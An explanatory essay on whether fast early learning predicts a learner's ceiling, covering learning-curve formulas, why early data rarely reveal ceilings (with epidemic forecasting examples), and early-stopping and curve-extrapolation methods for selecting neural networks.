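# Does fast early learning predict how good a learner will become?

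## Learning speed, current level and ceiling

A learning curve plots performance against experience. Experience can mean practice trials, training examples, years of schooling or the amount of calculation a computer has done, and performance can mean words typed per minute, problems solved or errors made. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus usually gets credit for the first such curves. His 1885 book reported how many repetitions a person needs to memorise longer and longer strings of meaningless syllables (Viering and Loog, *The Shape of Learning Curves*, 2021).

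Researchers have since drawn learning curves for factory workers, laboratory animals and machines, and people often use the early part of a curve to guess at the rest. A pupil who learns first-year mathematics quickly seems likely to become a mathematician. A neural network whose errors fall quickly in the first hour of training seems worth keeping. Forecasters extrapolate from a few years of fast progress in artificial intelligence. In each case, people infer how good a learner can eventually become from how fast it improves at first. Whether the inference works is mostly an empirical question, and the answer may differ between pupils and networks. But some of the confusion arises because words like "talent" and "promise" cover several different quantities.

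### What a curve contains

The *starting level* is performance before any of the experience on the horizontal axis. *Learning speed* is how fast performance improves per unit of experience. A steep curve on the plot means fast learning, although in everyday English a "steep learning curve" means a hard subject. The *current level* is performance at a given moment. The *ceiling* is the value the curve approaches as experience grows without limit under fixed conditions. Mathematicians call it an asymptote, and Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, call it the limit performance. Where the measure counts errors or seconds, lower is better, and the ceiling is the value the curve falls towards.

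A test taken today measures a learner's current level, which depends on their starting level, their learning speed and how much experience they have had. Suppose two children both read 90 words a minute. The first read 80 a year ago, and the second read 20 three months ago. The second child has been learning much faster.

Starting level can also be nearly unrelated to speed of improvement in real data. In *High-stakes psychomotor ability assessment* (2025), Draheim, Sibley and colleagues had 146 naval flight students and 119 enlisted sailors take the US Navy's airplane-tracking tests, which use a throttle and a joystick, six times over two days. Both groups improved a great deal. The correlation between starting level and speed of improvement was −0.18 on the throttle task and −0.08 on the joystick task, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. (A correlation runs from −1 to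 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together, with 0 meaning no linear relation.) Participants' rankings also changed, with a rank correlation between first and sixth attempts of 0.68 on one task and 0.78 on the other. Draheim and colleagues estimate that by the sixth attempt the average participant had covered only 62% of the distance from starting level to ceiling, but they warn that six attempts are too few to determine any individual's ceiling precisely.

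Learners can also have different ceilings without differing in learning speed. In *Are There Age-Related Differences in the Ability to Learn Configural Responses?*, younger and older adults practised a reaction-time task. On the first day, the younger group was approaching a limit 284 milliseconds shorter than the older group's, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they approached their limits.

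### Three common shapes

Most of the curves that researchers fit follow one of three formulas. In each, P(t) is performance after t units of experience and P∞ is the ceiling.

The exponential curve is

P(t) = P∞ − (P∞ − P₀) · e^(−γt)

where P₀ is the starting level, e is the constant 2.718… and γ (gamma) sets the speed. Each unit of experience removes the same share of whatever gap remains. *Learning to explore the structure of kinematic objects in a virtual environment* gives the example of a person who learns, on every trial, 20% of what is left to learn. With γ = 0.10 the share is about 9.5%, and the gap halves roughly every seven units.

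The power law is

P(t) = P∞ − b · t^(−c)

where b is the gap at t = 1 and c is a positive exponent. Here the share removed per unit shrinks as experience accumulates, while each *doubling* of experience removes a constant share. With c = 0.5, going from 10 trials to 20 closes 29% of the gap, and closing the next 29% takes another 20 trials. The engineer T. Wright found this pattern in aircraft factories in 1936: every doubling of the total number of planes built cut the labour per plane by the same fraction.

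The logistic curve is S-shaped:

P(t) = P∞ / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where m is the midpoint, at which performance has reached half the ceiling, and k sets the steepness. Growth is almost exponential at first, fastest at the midpoint, and slow again near the top. A logistic learner in its first few trials can look hopeless.

Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, derives exponential, logistic and power-law learning curves from one model. In the model, L is the share of a task that the learner has mastered, and 1 − L is the share still missing. If the gain per trial is proportional to 1 − L, the curve is exponential. If it is proportional to L(1 − L), so that existing knowledge helps the learner acquire more, the curve is logistic. If it is proportional to (1 − L) raised to a power above one, so that the last parts are disproportionately hard to learn, the curve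 is a power law. Novikov then shows that the same learner can produce different curves in different environments. A learner that masters any situation the first time it comes up has an exponential curve if all situations are equally common, but a power-law curve if a few are common and very many are rare, with frequencies that also follow a power law. The shape of a curve is therefore poor evidence about what goes on inside the learner.

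Researchers also disagree on which shape is right. For human practice, psychologists long favoured the power law, but according to *Refining the Law of Practice*, that shape came from averaging over people who individually follow something closer to an exponential. In most of the tasks the paper examines, an exponential with a delay at the start fit best. For machine learning, Viering and Loog find that a power law with a non-zero limit is a good candidate in many studies, but conclude that no universal form exists. The choice matters most when estimating a ceiling from early points, because different formulas can fit the same early points and level off at different heights.

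### Two learners whose curves cross

Take two invented learners who both start at zero and both follow exponential curves:

A(t) = 60(1 − e^(−0.10t))

B(t) = 90(1 − e^(−0.04t))

| Experience (t) | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 16 |
| 10 | 38 | 30 |
| 23 | 54 | 54 |
| 50 | 60 | 78 |
| 100 | 60 | 88 |
| without limit | 60 | 90 |

A initially learns faster by both measures. It closes 9.5% of the remaining gap to its ceiling per unit of experience, compared with 3.9% for B, and it initially gains 6 points per unit, compared with 3.6. At t = 10, A leads 38 to 30. The curves cross near t = 23, and B ends up 30 points higher. An observer who stopped at t = 20 would have seen A ahead at every measurement.

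This outcome is not inevitable. If the ceilings are swapped, so that A approaches 90 and B approaches 60, and the speed constants stay the same, A leads from the first trial and never loses the lead. The formula allows any speed constant to be combined with any ceiling, so only data can show whether the two are related in pupils, athletes or neural networks. Some real learning curves do cross, and Viering and Loog point out that a single summary score for each learner hides these crossings.

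"Learning speed" can mean either the raw points a learner gains or the share of the gap to the ceiling that the learner closes. On an exponential curve, the points gained per unit at the start equal γ multiplied by the distance from the starting level to the ceiling (0.10 × 60 for A, 0.04 × 90 for B), so early speed in raw points depends partly on the ceiling. The share of the gap closed does not, but computing it requires knowing where the ceiling is.

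### Three questions that sound alike

"Does fast early learning predict final ability?" can mean at least three things:

- Where will this one learner's curve end?
- Which of these two learners will finish ahead?
- Do fast starters in a population finish higher on average?

Judging which of two learners has the higher ceiling is easier than estimating either ceiling, because an observer can get the order right while being badly wrong about both heights. A third question is how early speed relates to final level across a population. Most research on people addresses this question, because a study of many learners naturally produces a correlation between the two.

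Suppose that the correlation between early learning speed and final level is 0.5, which would count as strong in most research on human abilities, and that the two follow a joint normal distribution. Fast starters then finish higher on average, but in a randomly chosen pair of learners, the faster starter finishes ahead only two times in three. Knowing a learner's early speed reduces the typical error in predicting their final level by just 13%. The correlation also doesn't show how high anyone's ceiling is, because it would be the same if every learner's final level were halved. To predict one learner's final level, a researcher also needs records of comparable learners followed to the end, and even then the typical error is large.

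An engineer might accurately forecast the end of one training run from its first half without knowing whether fast-starting runs generally finish higher. Parents make the opposite and more familiar mistake when they read a study of several thousand pupils as a prediction about their own child.

### A ceiling belongs to its conditions

A learner's ceiling is defined under fixed conditions. Novikov requires the learner to repeat the same actions with the same goal in an unchanged environment, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a change in performance came from the learner or the surroundings. One of Novikov's models shows how the ceiling depends on those conditions. If a learner masters a missing item with probability w when it comes up, and forgets a mastered one with probability u, performance levels off at w/(w + u). With w = 0.3 and u = 0.1, the ceiling is 75%. A revision schedule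 that halved the probability of forgetting would raise it to 86% for the same person and material.

A change of method can have a similar effect. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 individual curves of 500 measurements each from four cognitive tasks. Several power laws in sequence fit the curves significantly better than a single one. At the transition from one power law to the next, performance dropped briefly and then typically rose above its earlier level. This is what we would expect if people were switching to a better method, but the curves alone don't show whether they did.

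A learner's ceiling also depends on how many examples it has to learn from. Mohr and van Rijn separate curves that plot performance against the number of distinct examples from curves that plot it against repeated passes over a fixed set. Repetition is limited by what the learner can extract from that set, so a program that has levelled off on ten thousand pictures may have a much higher ceiling on a million. The test can impose a ceiling too, since no one can score above 100% on an exam, even if they have more to learn and keep learning. When someone says that a learner "has reached its ceiling", it is fair to ask which method, material and test they mean.

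### How a neural network is trained

Many of the cleanest learning curves come from neural networks, because engineers can restart a network from the same point and change one condition at a time. A network consists of layers of simple connected units, and the strength of each connection is a number called a *weight*. Training adjusts the weights after mistakes so that performance improves (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

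In each step of training, roughly speaking, a language model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to what might come next. A formula compares those probabilities with the actual continuation to calculate the *loss*, a number that measures the prediction error. The training algorithm then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in those directions, and moves on to the next batch of text. The engineer controls the size of the shifts through a setting called the *learning rate*. Psychologists sometimes use the same phrase for learning speed, which is measured from the results of learning rather than chosen beforehand. The engineer's setting can also affect the ceiling. In a standard mathematical case that Novikov describes, with a constant learning rate and noisy estimates of the right direction, the loss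 settles above its minimum by an amount proportional to the learning rate.

*Compute* is the amount of calculation spent on training. A common approximation for language models is six operations per weight for every word fragment processed, so compute increases with both the size of the network and the amount of text. Most learning curves for large models have either compute or the number of training examples on the horizontal axis.

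Developers train large models in stages. In *pretraining*, the network processes a huge and varied body of text, images or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining curves usually show loss falling. Further training then adapts the model. One widely used method is *reinforcement learning*, in which the system tries actions and the algorithm adjusts it according to the reward they earn. In mathematics, the action is a written solution, and the reward can depend only on whether the answer is right. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, for instance, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) drew 512 problems at each step, had the model write 16 answers to each, and repeated this for 200 steps. Curves for this kind of training usually show the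 share of problems solved, which rises and cannot exceed 1.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit such curves with a formula that keeps speed and ceiling apart:

R(C) = R₀ + (R∞ − R₀) / (1 + (C½ / C)^s)

R(C) is the share of problems solved after compute C, R₀ is the share at the start, and R∞ is the ceiling. C½ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and s sets how steeply the curve climbs. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of compute. The team trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems and changed one ingredient at a time. A scheme that reduced the chips' idle time made the model improve faster but left the ceiling about the same. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, well outside the margin of about 0.02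 that the team found when it repeated one recipe three times. But the same change made little difference to a model of that size when all the team's other improvements were in place.

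## Why an early curve seldom reveals its ceiling

Fitting a formula to a learning curve can give an estimate of the ceiling even if the measurements contain almost no information about it. Statisticians treat this as a problem of identifiability, and Sharp, Browning and colleagues (2021), in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry*, distinguish two forms. A model is structurally identifiable if unlimited, perfectly accurate data would determine its constants. It is practically identifiable if the limited, noisy data actually available can determine them precisely enough to be useful. A logistic curve is structurally identifiable, but its ceiling usually isn't practically identifiable from early data alone.

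### Ten times the ceiling, nearly the same start

Take a logistic curve that starts at 1 and has an initial growth rate of 0.5 per unit of experience:

y(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−0.5t))

The slope of the curve at any moment is 0.5 · y · (1 − y/K), where y is performance and K is the ceiling. The ceiling appears only in the last factor, which slows growth. At a performance of 5, a ceiling of 100 slows growth by 5%, and a ceiling of 1,000 slows it by 0.5%. So while performance is far below the ceiling, the curve depends almost entirely on the starting level and the growth rate.

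| Experience (t) | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.67 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 16.9 | 19.7 |
| 8 | 36 | 52 |
| 12 | 80 | 288 |
| without limit | 100 | 1,000 |

At t = 4 the two curves are 0.4 points apart, although one ceiling is ten times the other. Real measurements are noisy, and day-to-day variation of half a point in a learner's score would hide that difference.

The observer's task is harder than the table suggests, because the growth rate must also be estimated from the same few measurements. With a growth rate of 0.487 instead of 0.5, the second curve stays within about 1% of the first up to t = 4. A pure exponential with a growth rate of 0.485, which has no ceiling, stays within about 1.3% of the first curve over the same period. The early data are therefore compatible with a ceiling of 100, a ceiling of 1,000 or no ceiling.

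Biologists have the same problem with growing tissue. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) shows that 22 observations from the first five days of tumour growth are enough to recover the growth rate of a logistic model, but not the tumour's maximum size. Even deliberately moving the ceiling has little effect on early growth. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) finds that when an experimenter can shift the ceiling for part of a run, an early shift improves the estimates less than a later one.

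### How a 2% error becomes a 250% error

Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem (2022), in *Accuracy of predicting epidemic outbreaks*, give a formula that makes the problem easy to see. Three evenly spaced readings y₁, y₂ and y₃ from a logistic curve fix its ceiling exactly:

K = y₁ + (y₂ − y₁)² / (y₂ · Φ), where Φ = y₂/y₃ − y₁/y₂

Φ (phi) measures how far growth has fallen short of a pure exponential, for which Φ is zero. The formula divides by Φ, which is very close to zero early in a logistic curve.

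For the curve with a ceiling of 100, the readings at t = 0, 2 and 4 are 1, 2.67 and 6.95, which makes Φ about 0.011. If the last reading is 2% too high, the formula gives a ceiling of 347, and if it is 2% too low, 58. If it is 3% too high, no logistic curve passes through the three points. With readings at t = 0, 6 and 12, the last of which is past the midpoint at t = 9.2, the same 2% error moves the estimate only to 97 or 103.

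Prasse and colleagues also calculate how much a small error in the last reading grows in the predicted ceiling. For a curve with a growth rate of 0.5, observed for a third of the time to its midpoint, the error grows by a factor of more than 10,000. Their earlier draft, *Fundamental Limits of Predicting Epidemic Outbreaks* (Prasse, Achterberg and Van Mieghem, 2020), gives a factor of more than 100 for a similar curve observed for half the time to its midpoint. Both factors apply to absolute errors, which may be small in early readings because the readings themselves are small. They suggest, as a rule of thumb, that nobody can forecast the outcome accurately as long as the data form a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

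Learning curves that slow down from the start, such as the exponential curves of the previous section, are less misleading, but their ceilings can still be hard to tell apart early on. A learner approaching a ceiling of 60 with a speed constant of 0.10 and one approaching a ceiling of 120 with a speed constant of 0.05 both begin by gaining 6 points per unit of experience. After two units they stand at 10.9 and 11.4. After ten they stand at 38 and 47, and a careful observer could tell them apart.

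### Curves that perfect data cannot separate

All of this assumes that the curve is logistic, and Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, point out that the results depend heavily on that assumption. In a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls by an amount proportional to performance, so a sufficiently precise observer could detect the fall from the beginning. Real processes need not behave this way. The paper constructs a family of sigmoids (S-shaped curves) that grow exponentially until they are halfway to the ceiling and slow down only after that. Even infinitely many perfect readings below the halfway point would not reveal the ceiling. Fitting a logistic curve to those readings would still produce an estimate, but its information about the ceiling would come from the choice of formula.

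In a more realistic case from Sandberg and colleagues, the first people to adopt a new technology tend to be enthusiasts. If everybody else behaves differently, the early sales curve contains no information about where sales will level off. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated an epidemic in two subpopulations, containing 10% and 90% of the people. They found two quite different sets of immunity levels and incubation periods whose curves were the same for 18 days and then diverged strongly.

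S-curves fitted too early also tend to underestimate the ceiling. According to Sandberg and colleagues, such fits usually place the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. They therefore suggest treating an early estimate as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth will slow abruptly.

### Spain in March 2020

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied this problem in an epidemic that was still spreading. They took a standard model, which divides people into those who can catch the disease, those who have it and those who have recovered or died, and added a group in lockdown. People enter lockdown at rate q and leave it at rate p. If each infected person would infect R₀ others without a lockdown, the lockdown gradually lowers that number to R₀ · p/(q + p). The outbreak peaks and shrinks if this final number is below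 1, but if it is above 1, the outbreak slows for a while and then resumes exponential growth at a lower rate. The curve of infections bends at first in both cases, so the bend is not good evidence that a peak is coming.

The team fitted the model to Spain's daily case numbers up to 29 March 2020. The model fitted those numbers well and gave a 26% probability that the outbreak would peak under the existing measures. Its 95% range for future cases included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. The outbreak peaked around 18 April, but the government had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended. Castro and colleagues think the closure may have mattered a good deal, so the peak doesn't show that 26% was a bad estimate.

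Even error-free data left a wide range of possible futures. The team generated such data from the model itself, with constants under which lockdown fails to stop the outbreak, and fitted only the growth phase. The fit still left a 3% chance that lockdown would succeed. Three error-free readings determine a logistic curve exactly, but this fitting method allows for errors in the data even when there are none, as any real forecaster must. Even after the peak, with data up to 9 May, the predicted date at which active cases would fall below 1,000 was spread over about three months.

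Prasse and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fitted logistic curves to the first third of the first Covid-19 wave in Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands and South Africa. The curves matched the recorded cases but gave usable forecasts for only about four days.

In both epidemics and learning, a close fit to past data reveals little about the ceiling, because curves with very different ceilings fit that data equally well. But the size of these errors in epidemics is not a reliable guide to the classroom, because infections cause more infections, whereas many learning curves have no exponential phase.

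### How much of the curve belongs to the learner

Novikov's model raises a different difficulty: an early curve may say more about the material than about the person or machine learning it. The model defines the level of learning as the probability that the next situation is one the learner has already mastered and not forgotten. Take the learner of the previous section, who masters every situation at the first encounter, and suppose that situation k comes up with probability pₖ. If the learner never forgets, then after t encounters the share still missing is the chance that the next situation has not come up before, and the level of learning is

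L(t) = 1 − Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)^t

where Σ means a sum over all situations. With N equally frequent situations, this becomes 1 − (1 − 1/N)^t, which is very nearly the exponential curve 1 − e^(−t/N). If the frequency of the k-th most common situation is instead proportional to k^−(1+β), the share still unmastered falls roughly as the power law t^(−β/(1+β)). For β = 1 the exponent is one half, and halving what remains takes four times the experience. For β = 0.5 it takes eight times.

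In an invented example, the same learner takes two courses. The first consists of 100 equally common situations. In the second, ten common situations make up half of all encounters and 1,000 rare ones make up the other half. After 10 encounters, the learner's level is 10% on the first course and 20% on the second. After 100, the levels are 63% and 52%, and after 500 they are 99% and 61%. The curves cross, although the learner is the same and the ceiling is 100% in both courses.

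Novikov concludes that the shape of a learning curve reflects mainly the environment and only secondarily the learner. The mathematics supports this within the model, but in the model each situation is either mastered or not, so learning one thing never helps with another. Novikov acknowledges that this omits transfer of skill, interference and generalization, and that psychologists regard these as decisive for skill formation. Learners plausibly differ in these ways too. A pupil who sees that two problems share a principle gets more out of each encounter than one who memorises them separately, but the model can't represent this difference. The conclusion is best read as a warning against comparing early curves from different material. It doesn't establish that differences between learners on the same material are unimportant.

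### What makes prediction possible

The simplest remedy is to wait for more of the curve. Debecker and Modis fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. They found that when at least half of the curve had been observed and the error on each point was below 10%, the estimated ceiling was within 20% of the true value, at 90% confidence. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports that estimates of the final size of the 2015 and 2016 Zika outbreaks in Brazil converged once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

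Waiting until the midpoint to estimate the ceiling works only if the curve follows the assumed formula. Sandberg and colleagues construct curves that are identical up to the midpoint and then level off at different heights. It can also be hard to tell whether the midpoint has passed, because a temporary slowdown looks much the same at first.

Outside knowledge can replace some of the missing data. A disease cannot infect more people than exist, and a pupil cannot score above the maximum on a test. In the worked example, a known upper bound of 120 would rule out the ceiling of 1,000. A bound far above the true ceiling helps little. Knowing roughly when growth must slow is also useful. The Zika forecasters could reason that the turning point had probably come before May, when mosquito numbers start to drop each year.

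Knowing the growth rate should also help, but Sandberg and colleagues' evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They simulated five noisy readings from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, all taken before the midpoint, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. But they had assumed that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely. The average of that range is 1, so an estimate that ignored the data would have been exactly right. The individual estimates also varied slightly more when the growth rate was known.

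Completed curves from similar learners are often the most practical help. Sharp and colleagues note that results from previous studies can make up for data that are too weak on their own. An observer with several hundred finished curves can find the learners who started the same way and see where they ended, instead of extrapolating from one learner's first few points. Engineers have automated this for neural networks with programs trained on past runs. The method needs no theory of learning, but it works only if early speed and ceiling are related among those learners and the new learner comes from the same population.

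### Three imagined populations

With forgetting restored, Novikov's model can produce populations in which speed and ceiling are related in quite different ways. As before, the ceiling is w/(w + u), where w is the probability of mastering an unmastered situation and u is the probability of forgetting a mastered one. With N equally common situations, the gain on the first trial is w/N. In the table below, all fast starters gain 0.8 percentage points on the first trial, and all slow starters gain 0.2.

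| Population | Slow starters | Their ceiling | Fast starters | Their ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | w = 0.1, u = 0.1, N = 50 | 50% | w = 0.4, u = 0.1, N = 50 | 80% |
| Independent | w = 0.2, u = 0.05 or 0.2, N = 100 | 80% or 50% | w = 0.2, u = 0.05 or 0.2, N = 25 | 80% or 50% |
| Trade-off | w = 0.1, u = 0.025, N = 50 | 80% | w = 0.4, u = 0.4, N = 50 | 50% |

In the population with a shared cause, learners differ only in how readily they master things. Greater readiness raises both early speed and the ceiling, so a fast start strongly predicts a high ceiling. In the independent population, early speed depends on whether a learner takes a narrow or a broad course, and the ceiling depends on how much the learner forgets. If forgetting is unrelated to the choice of course, early speed does not predict the ceiling. In the population with a trade-off, quick learners forget even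 more quickly, so the fast starters finish lower.

All three populations contain the same two starting speeds and the same two ceilings, but a first-trial gain of 0.8 points means a ceiling of 80% in the first, an even chance of 80% or 50% in the second, and 50% in the third. Only finished curves can show which population a learner belongs to. Someone who had learned from the first population that fast starters finish high would pick the wrong learner every time when choosing between a fast and a slow starter from the third.

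## Picking the best model from its first training steps

Engineers who train neural networks routinely use early learning curves to predict which networks will end up best, and they can check these predictions by letting the discarded runs finish. Before training starts, they have to choose settings such as the number of layers, the number of units in each layer and the learning rate. Bad choices ruin the result, and there are too many combinations to try them all. Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter (2015), in *Speeding up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, tuned networks with as many as 52 such settings. Training one of their larger image-recognition networks took 6 to 12 hours, and they limited that search to 100 candidates.

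Most candidate models turn out mediocre, so an engineer who can spot them early has more compute left for the others. The engineer only has to judge which model will be ahead when training stops, usually at the end of a planned run of perhaps 100 or 300 passes through the training data. This doesn't require estimating any model's ceiling, which may still be some way above its performance at that point.

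### Successive halving

The simplest method is to train every candidate briefly, drop the worse half, train the survivors for longer and repeat until one is left. This is successive halving, which Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, took over from a related statistical problem. Each round gets an equal share of the compute. With 16 candidates and a budget of 640 passes through the training data, there are four rounds of 160 passes:

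| Round | Candidates | Extra passes for each | Passes so far for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 4 | 40 | 70 |
| 4 | 2 | 80 | 150 |

At the end of each round, the engineer compares the candidates' losses on examples held back from training. The winner gets 150 passes. Giving all 16 candidates that many would take 2,400 passes. In Jamieson and Talwalkar's experiments, successive halving typically reached accuracy comparable to standard methods about ten times faster.

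The risk is in the first round, which eliminates eight candidates after 7% of the training that the winner receives. Jamieson and Talwalkar give a condition under which such a comparison is safe. Two candidates must already be in their final order if, from then on, each one's loss stays closer to its final value than half the gap between the two final losses. For example, if the final losses are 0.20 and 0.30, the worse candidate can't look better once both losses stay within 0.05 of their final values.

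The condition is stricter than necessary, since two curves that never cross are in the right order from the first measurement. It also can't be checked during training, because a curve may approach its final value arbitrarily slowly, so nobody can be certain that a discarded candidate wouldn't have won. Successive halving can be run without checking the condition, and it finds the best candidate sooner when the curves settle quickly. An engineer who doesn't know what budget to set can start small and keep doubling it.

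### From eleven formulas to a trained forecaster

Successive halving uses only the latest point on each curve. Domhan and colleagues used the whole curve so far, in imitation of human experts, who often abandon a bad run after a few steps. Their program works as follows:

1. It models the curve as a weighted sum of 11 formulas from the literature, among them power laws and several S-shaped curves.
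2. It draws a large sample of weights and constants that are compatible with the points observed so far, with the more plausible ones appearing more often.
3. It extends each sampled curve to the end of the planned run.
4. It stops the run if the probability of matching or beating the best network found so far is 5% or less.

Very different ceilings can fit the same early points, so it is sensible for the program to keep every future curve that fits them and reject a model only if it loses in nearly all of them. However, these curves all come from the 11 formulas, and the program excludes any curve that ends below its starting level.

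In one set of tests on small photographs, early stopping cut the average search from 40 hours to 18. The search over larger networks took about 8 days on four graphics processors, and Domhan and colleagues estimate that it would have taken more than 20 without early stopping. Stopping runs early didn't noticeably hurt the result. The best small network found had a test error of 17.2% with early stopping and 17.5% without it. The program may well have discarded some good candidates, but that matters little if it keeps another that is nearly as good.

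Drawing the sample was slow. In *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023) found that the best version they tested took more than 100 seconds per forecast. They replaced it with a neural network called LC-PFN. They generated 10 million artificial learning curves from three formulas plus noise, hid the later part of each curve, and trained the network to estimate how likely different values were for the hidden part. Training took about eight hours and only had to happen once. Each forecast then took less than a tenth of a second.

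Adriaensen and colleagues tested LC-PFN on 20,000 real learning curves, 5,000 from each of four public collections, covering networks that process tables, text, images and protein sequences. Its forecasts were about as good as, or better than, those of the slow method that makes the same assumptions. They also used it to stop runs early on 53 tasks, giving each search a budget equal to 20 full runs and repeating it with 40 random orderings of the candidates per task. The search was two to six times faster than training every candidate to the end on 45 of the tasks, and up to twice as fast on five others.

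LC-PFN failed on the other three tasks, all image tasks from one collection, NAS-Bench-201, whose learning curves have an inflection point. Adriaensen and colleagues think this is the likely cause, since LC-PFN learned from artificial curves generated by formulas, and none of them had that shape. A common rule of thumb, which stops a run after a set number of passes without improvement, failed on the same tasks.

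The comparison was also fairly generous, because the program couldn't resume a run it had stopped, which ruled out successive halving as a competitor. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) note in *LCDB 1.1* that fitted formulas often do no better than choosing whichever candidate is ahead at the last measurement.

### Learning from finished runs

LC-PFN uses one partial curve at a time and no information about the settings that produced it. A more recent method uses both the settings and a set of finished runs. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Bayesian Optimization for Co-optimizing LLM Training Configurations*, looked for the best way to further train an existing language model, including which mixture of texts to use. They had 50,000 training steps in total, enough for 50 full runs of 1,000 steps each. They completed 30 full runs and used them to train a small network that predicts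 the result at step 1,000 from the settings and the first 100 steps. They used the remaining 20,000 steps for 200 runs of 100 steps each.

With the same budget, this method found better settings than three other search methods on all six language tasks, and two of those three also mixed short runs with full ones. The resulting model scored 86% on a set of school mathematics problems. The best combination of separate methods for choosing the texts and the settings scored 75%, but those methods couldn't use test scores as feedback, so early prediction explains only part of the difference.

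Chen and colleagues also found that a bad mixture of texts can make a model steadily *worse* at the task as training continues. Domhan and colleagues' program excludes such curves by assumption. A predictor trained on finished runs can learn to expect them, provided that some of those runs went wrong in the same way. The price is that 60% of the budget went on finished runs before the cheap search could start, and the predictor may not carry over to another task. Chen and colleagues leave that open. (Predicting a large model from smaller ones is a separate problem, with its own section below.)

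### Why fast learners might finish higher

So far, early performance has been a useful signal because engineers found that it worked. There is also a theoretical argument that faster learners should do better on new data. Bayesian statisticians judge a model by its *evidence*, also called the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the model gave to the data before seeing any of it. By the rules of probability, the evidence for a series of examples d₁, d₂, d₃ … is a product:

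P(all the data) = P(d₁) · P(d₂ given d₁) · P(d₃ given d₁ and d₂) · …

Each factor in the evidence measures how well the model predicts the next example after learning from the earlier ones. Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* that the negative logarithm of the product of these factors is the sum of the model's losses on each new example, which is the area under its learning curve. A model that needs only a few examples to predict well has a small area and therefore high evidence.

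Three invented models show how this works:

| Model | Probability given to each of four examples in turn | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.32 |
| Slow | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.19 |
| Flat | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.24 |

The first two models start and end at the same level, but the one that learns faster has higher evidence. Lyle and colleagues prove that, for linear models and infinitely wide neural networks, the losses during a suitable form of training give a lower bound on the logarithm of the evidence. High evidence comes with mathematical guarantees about performance on new data, according to *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023).

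The proof doesn't cover ordinary networks, but there is an intuitive reason to expect something similar. Each training step adjusts the network to one small batch of examples. If the adjustment also improves predictions on other batches, the loss falls quickly, and the network has presumably picked up a pattern that the batches share. A network that memorises each batch separately doesn't get this benefit, so it learns more slowly. When Lyle and colleagues trained several small networks to recognise pictures of clothing, those with a lower total training loss tended to have a lower test loss. They call this evidence preliminary.

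One objection is that the third model in the table has higher evidence than the slow model, even though it learns nothing and the slow model ends up predicting much better. This happens because the area under the curve depends on the starting level as well as on learning speed. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* reports a similar objection by Lotfi and colleagues, who show that a model that needs more steps to converge can still have higher evidence if it starts from a better position. Researchers also dispute whether evidence is the right criterion for choosing between models at all.

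### How well summed training loss predicts the ranking

In *Speedy Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search*, Ru, Schut and colleagues (2020) added up each network's training losses early in its run and checked whether the networks with the lowest totals had the highest accuracy after full training. They compared thousands of architectures (arrangements of layers and connections) from several families. During the first half of training, versions of this sum that give more weight to recent losses predicted the final ranking better than any of the alternatives, including accuracy on held-back examples at the same stage.

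Ru and colleagues also ran a harder test with weight sharing, a shortcut in which one large network contains all the candidates. Each candidate takes its weights from the large network and trains for another 100 batches. The table gives the rank correlations between the candidates' ranking in this test and the ranking they would get if each were trained separately from scratch.

| Family of candidates | How the large network was trained | Summed training loss | Held-back accuracy |
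|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | RandNAS | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | FairNAS | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | MultiPaths | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| DARTS | RandNAS | 0.30 | 0.11 |

If the underlying scores follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.84 means that a random pair of candidates will be ranked in the right order about 82% of the time. At 0.70 this falls to 75%, and at 0.30 to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The weakest result matters most in practice because it comes from DARTS, the larger and more widely used family. Even so, the ten DARTS candidates ranked highest by summed loss averaged 93.6% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for the ten with the best held-back accuracy.

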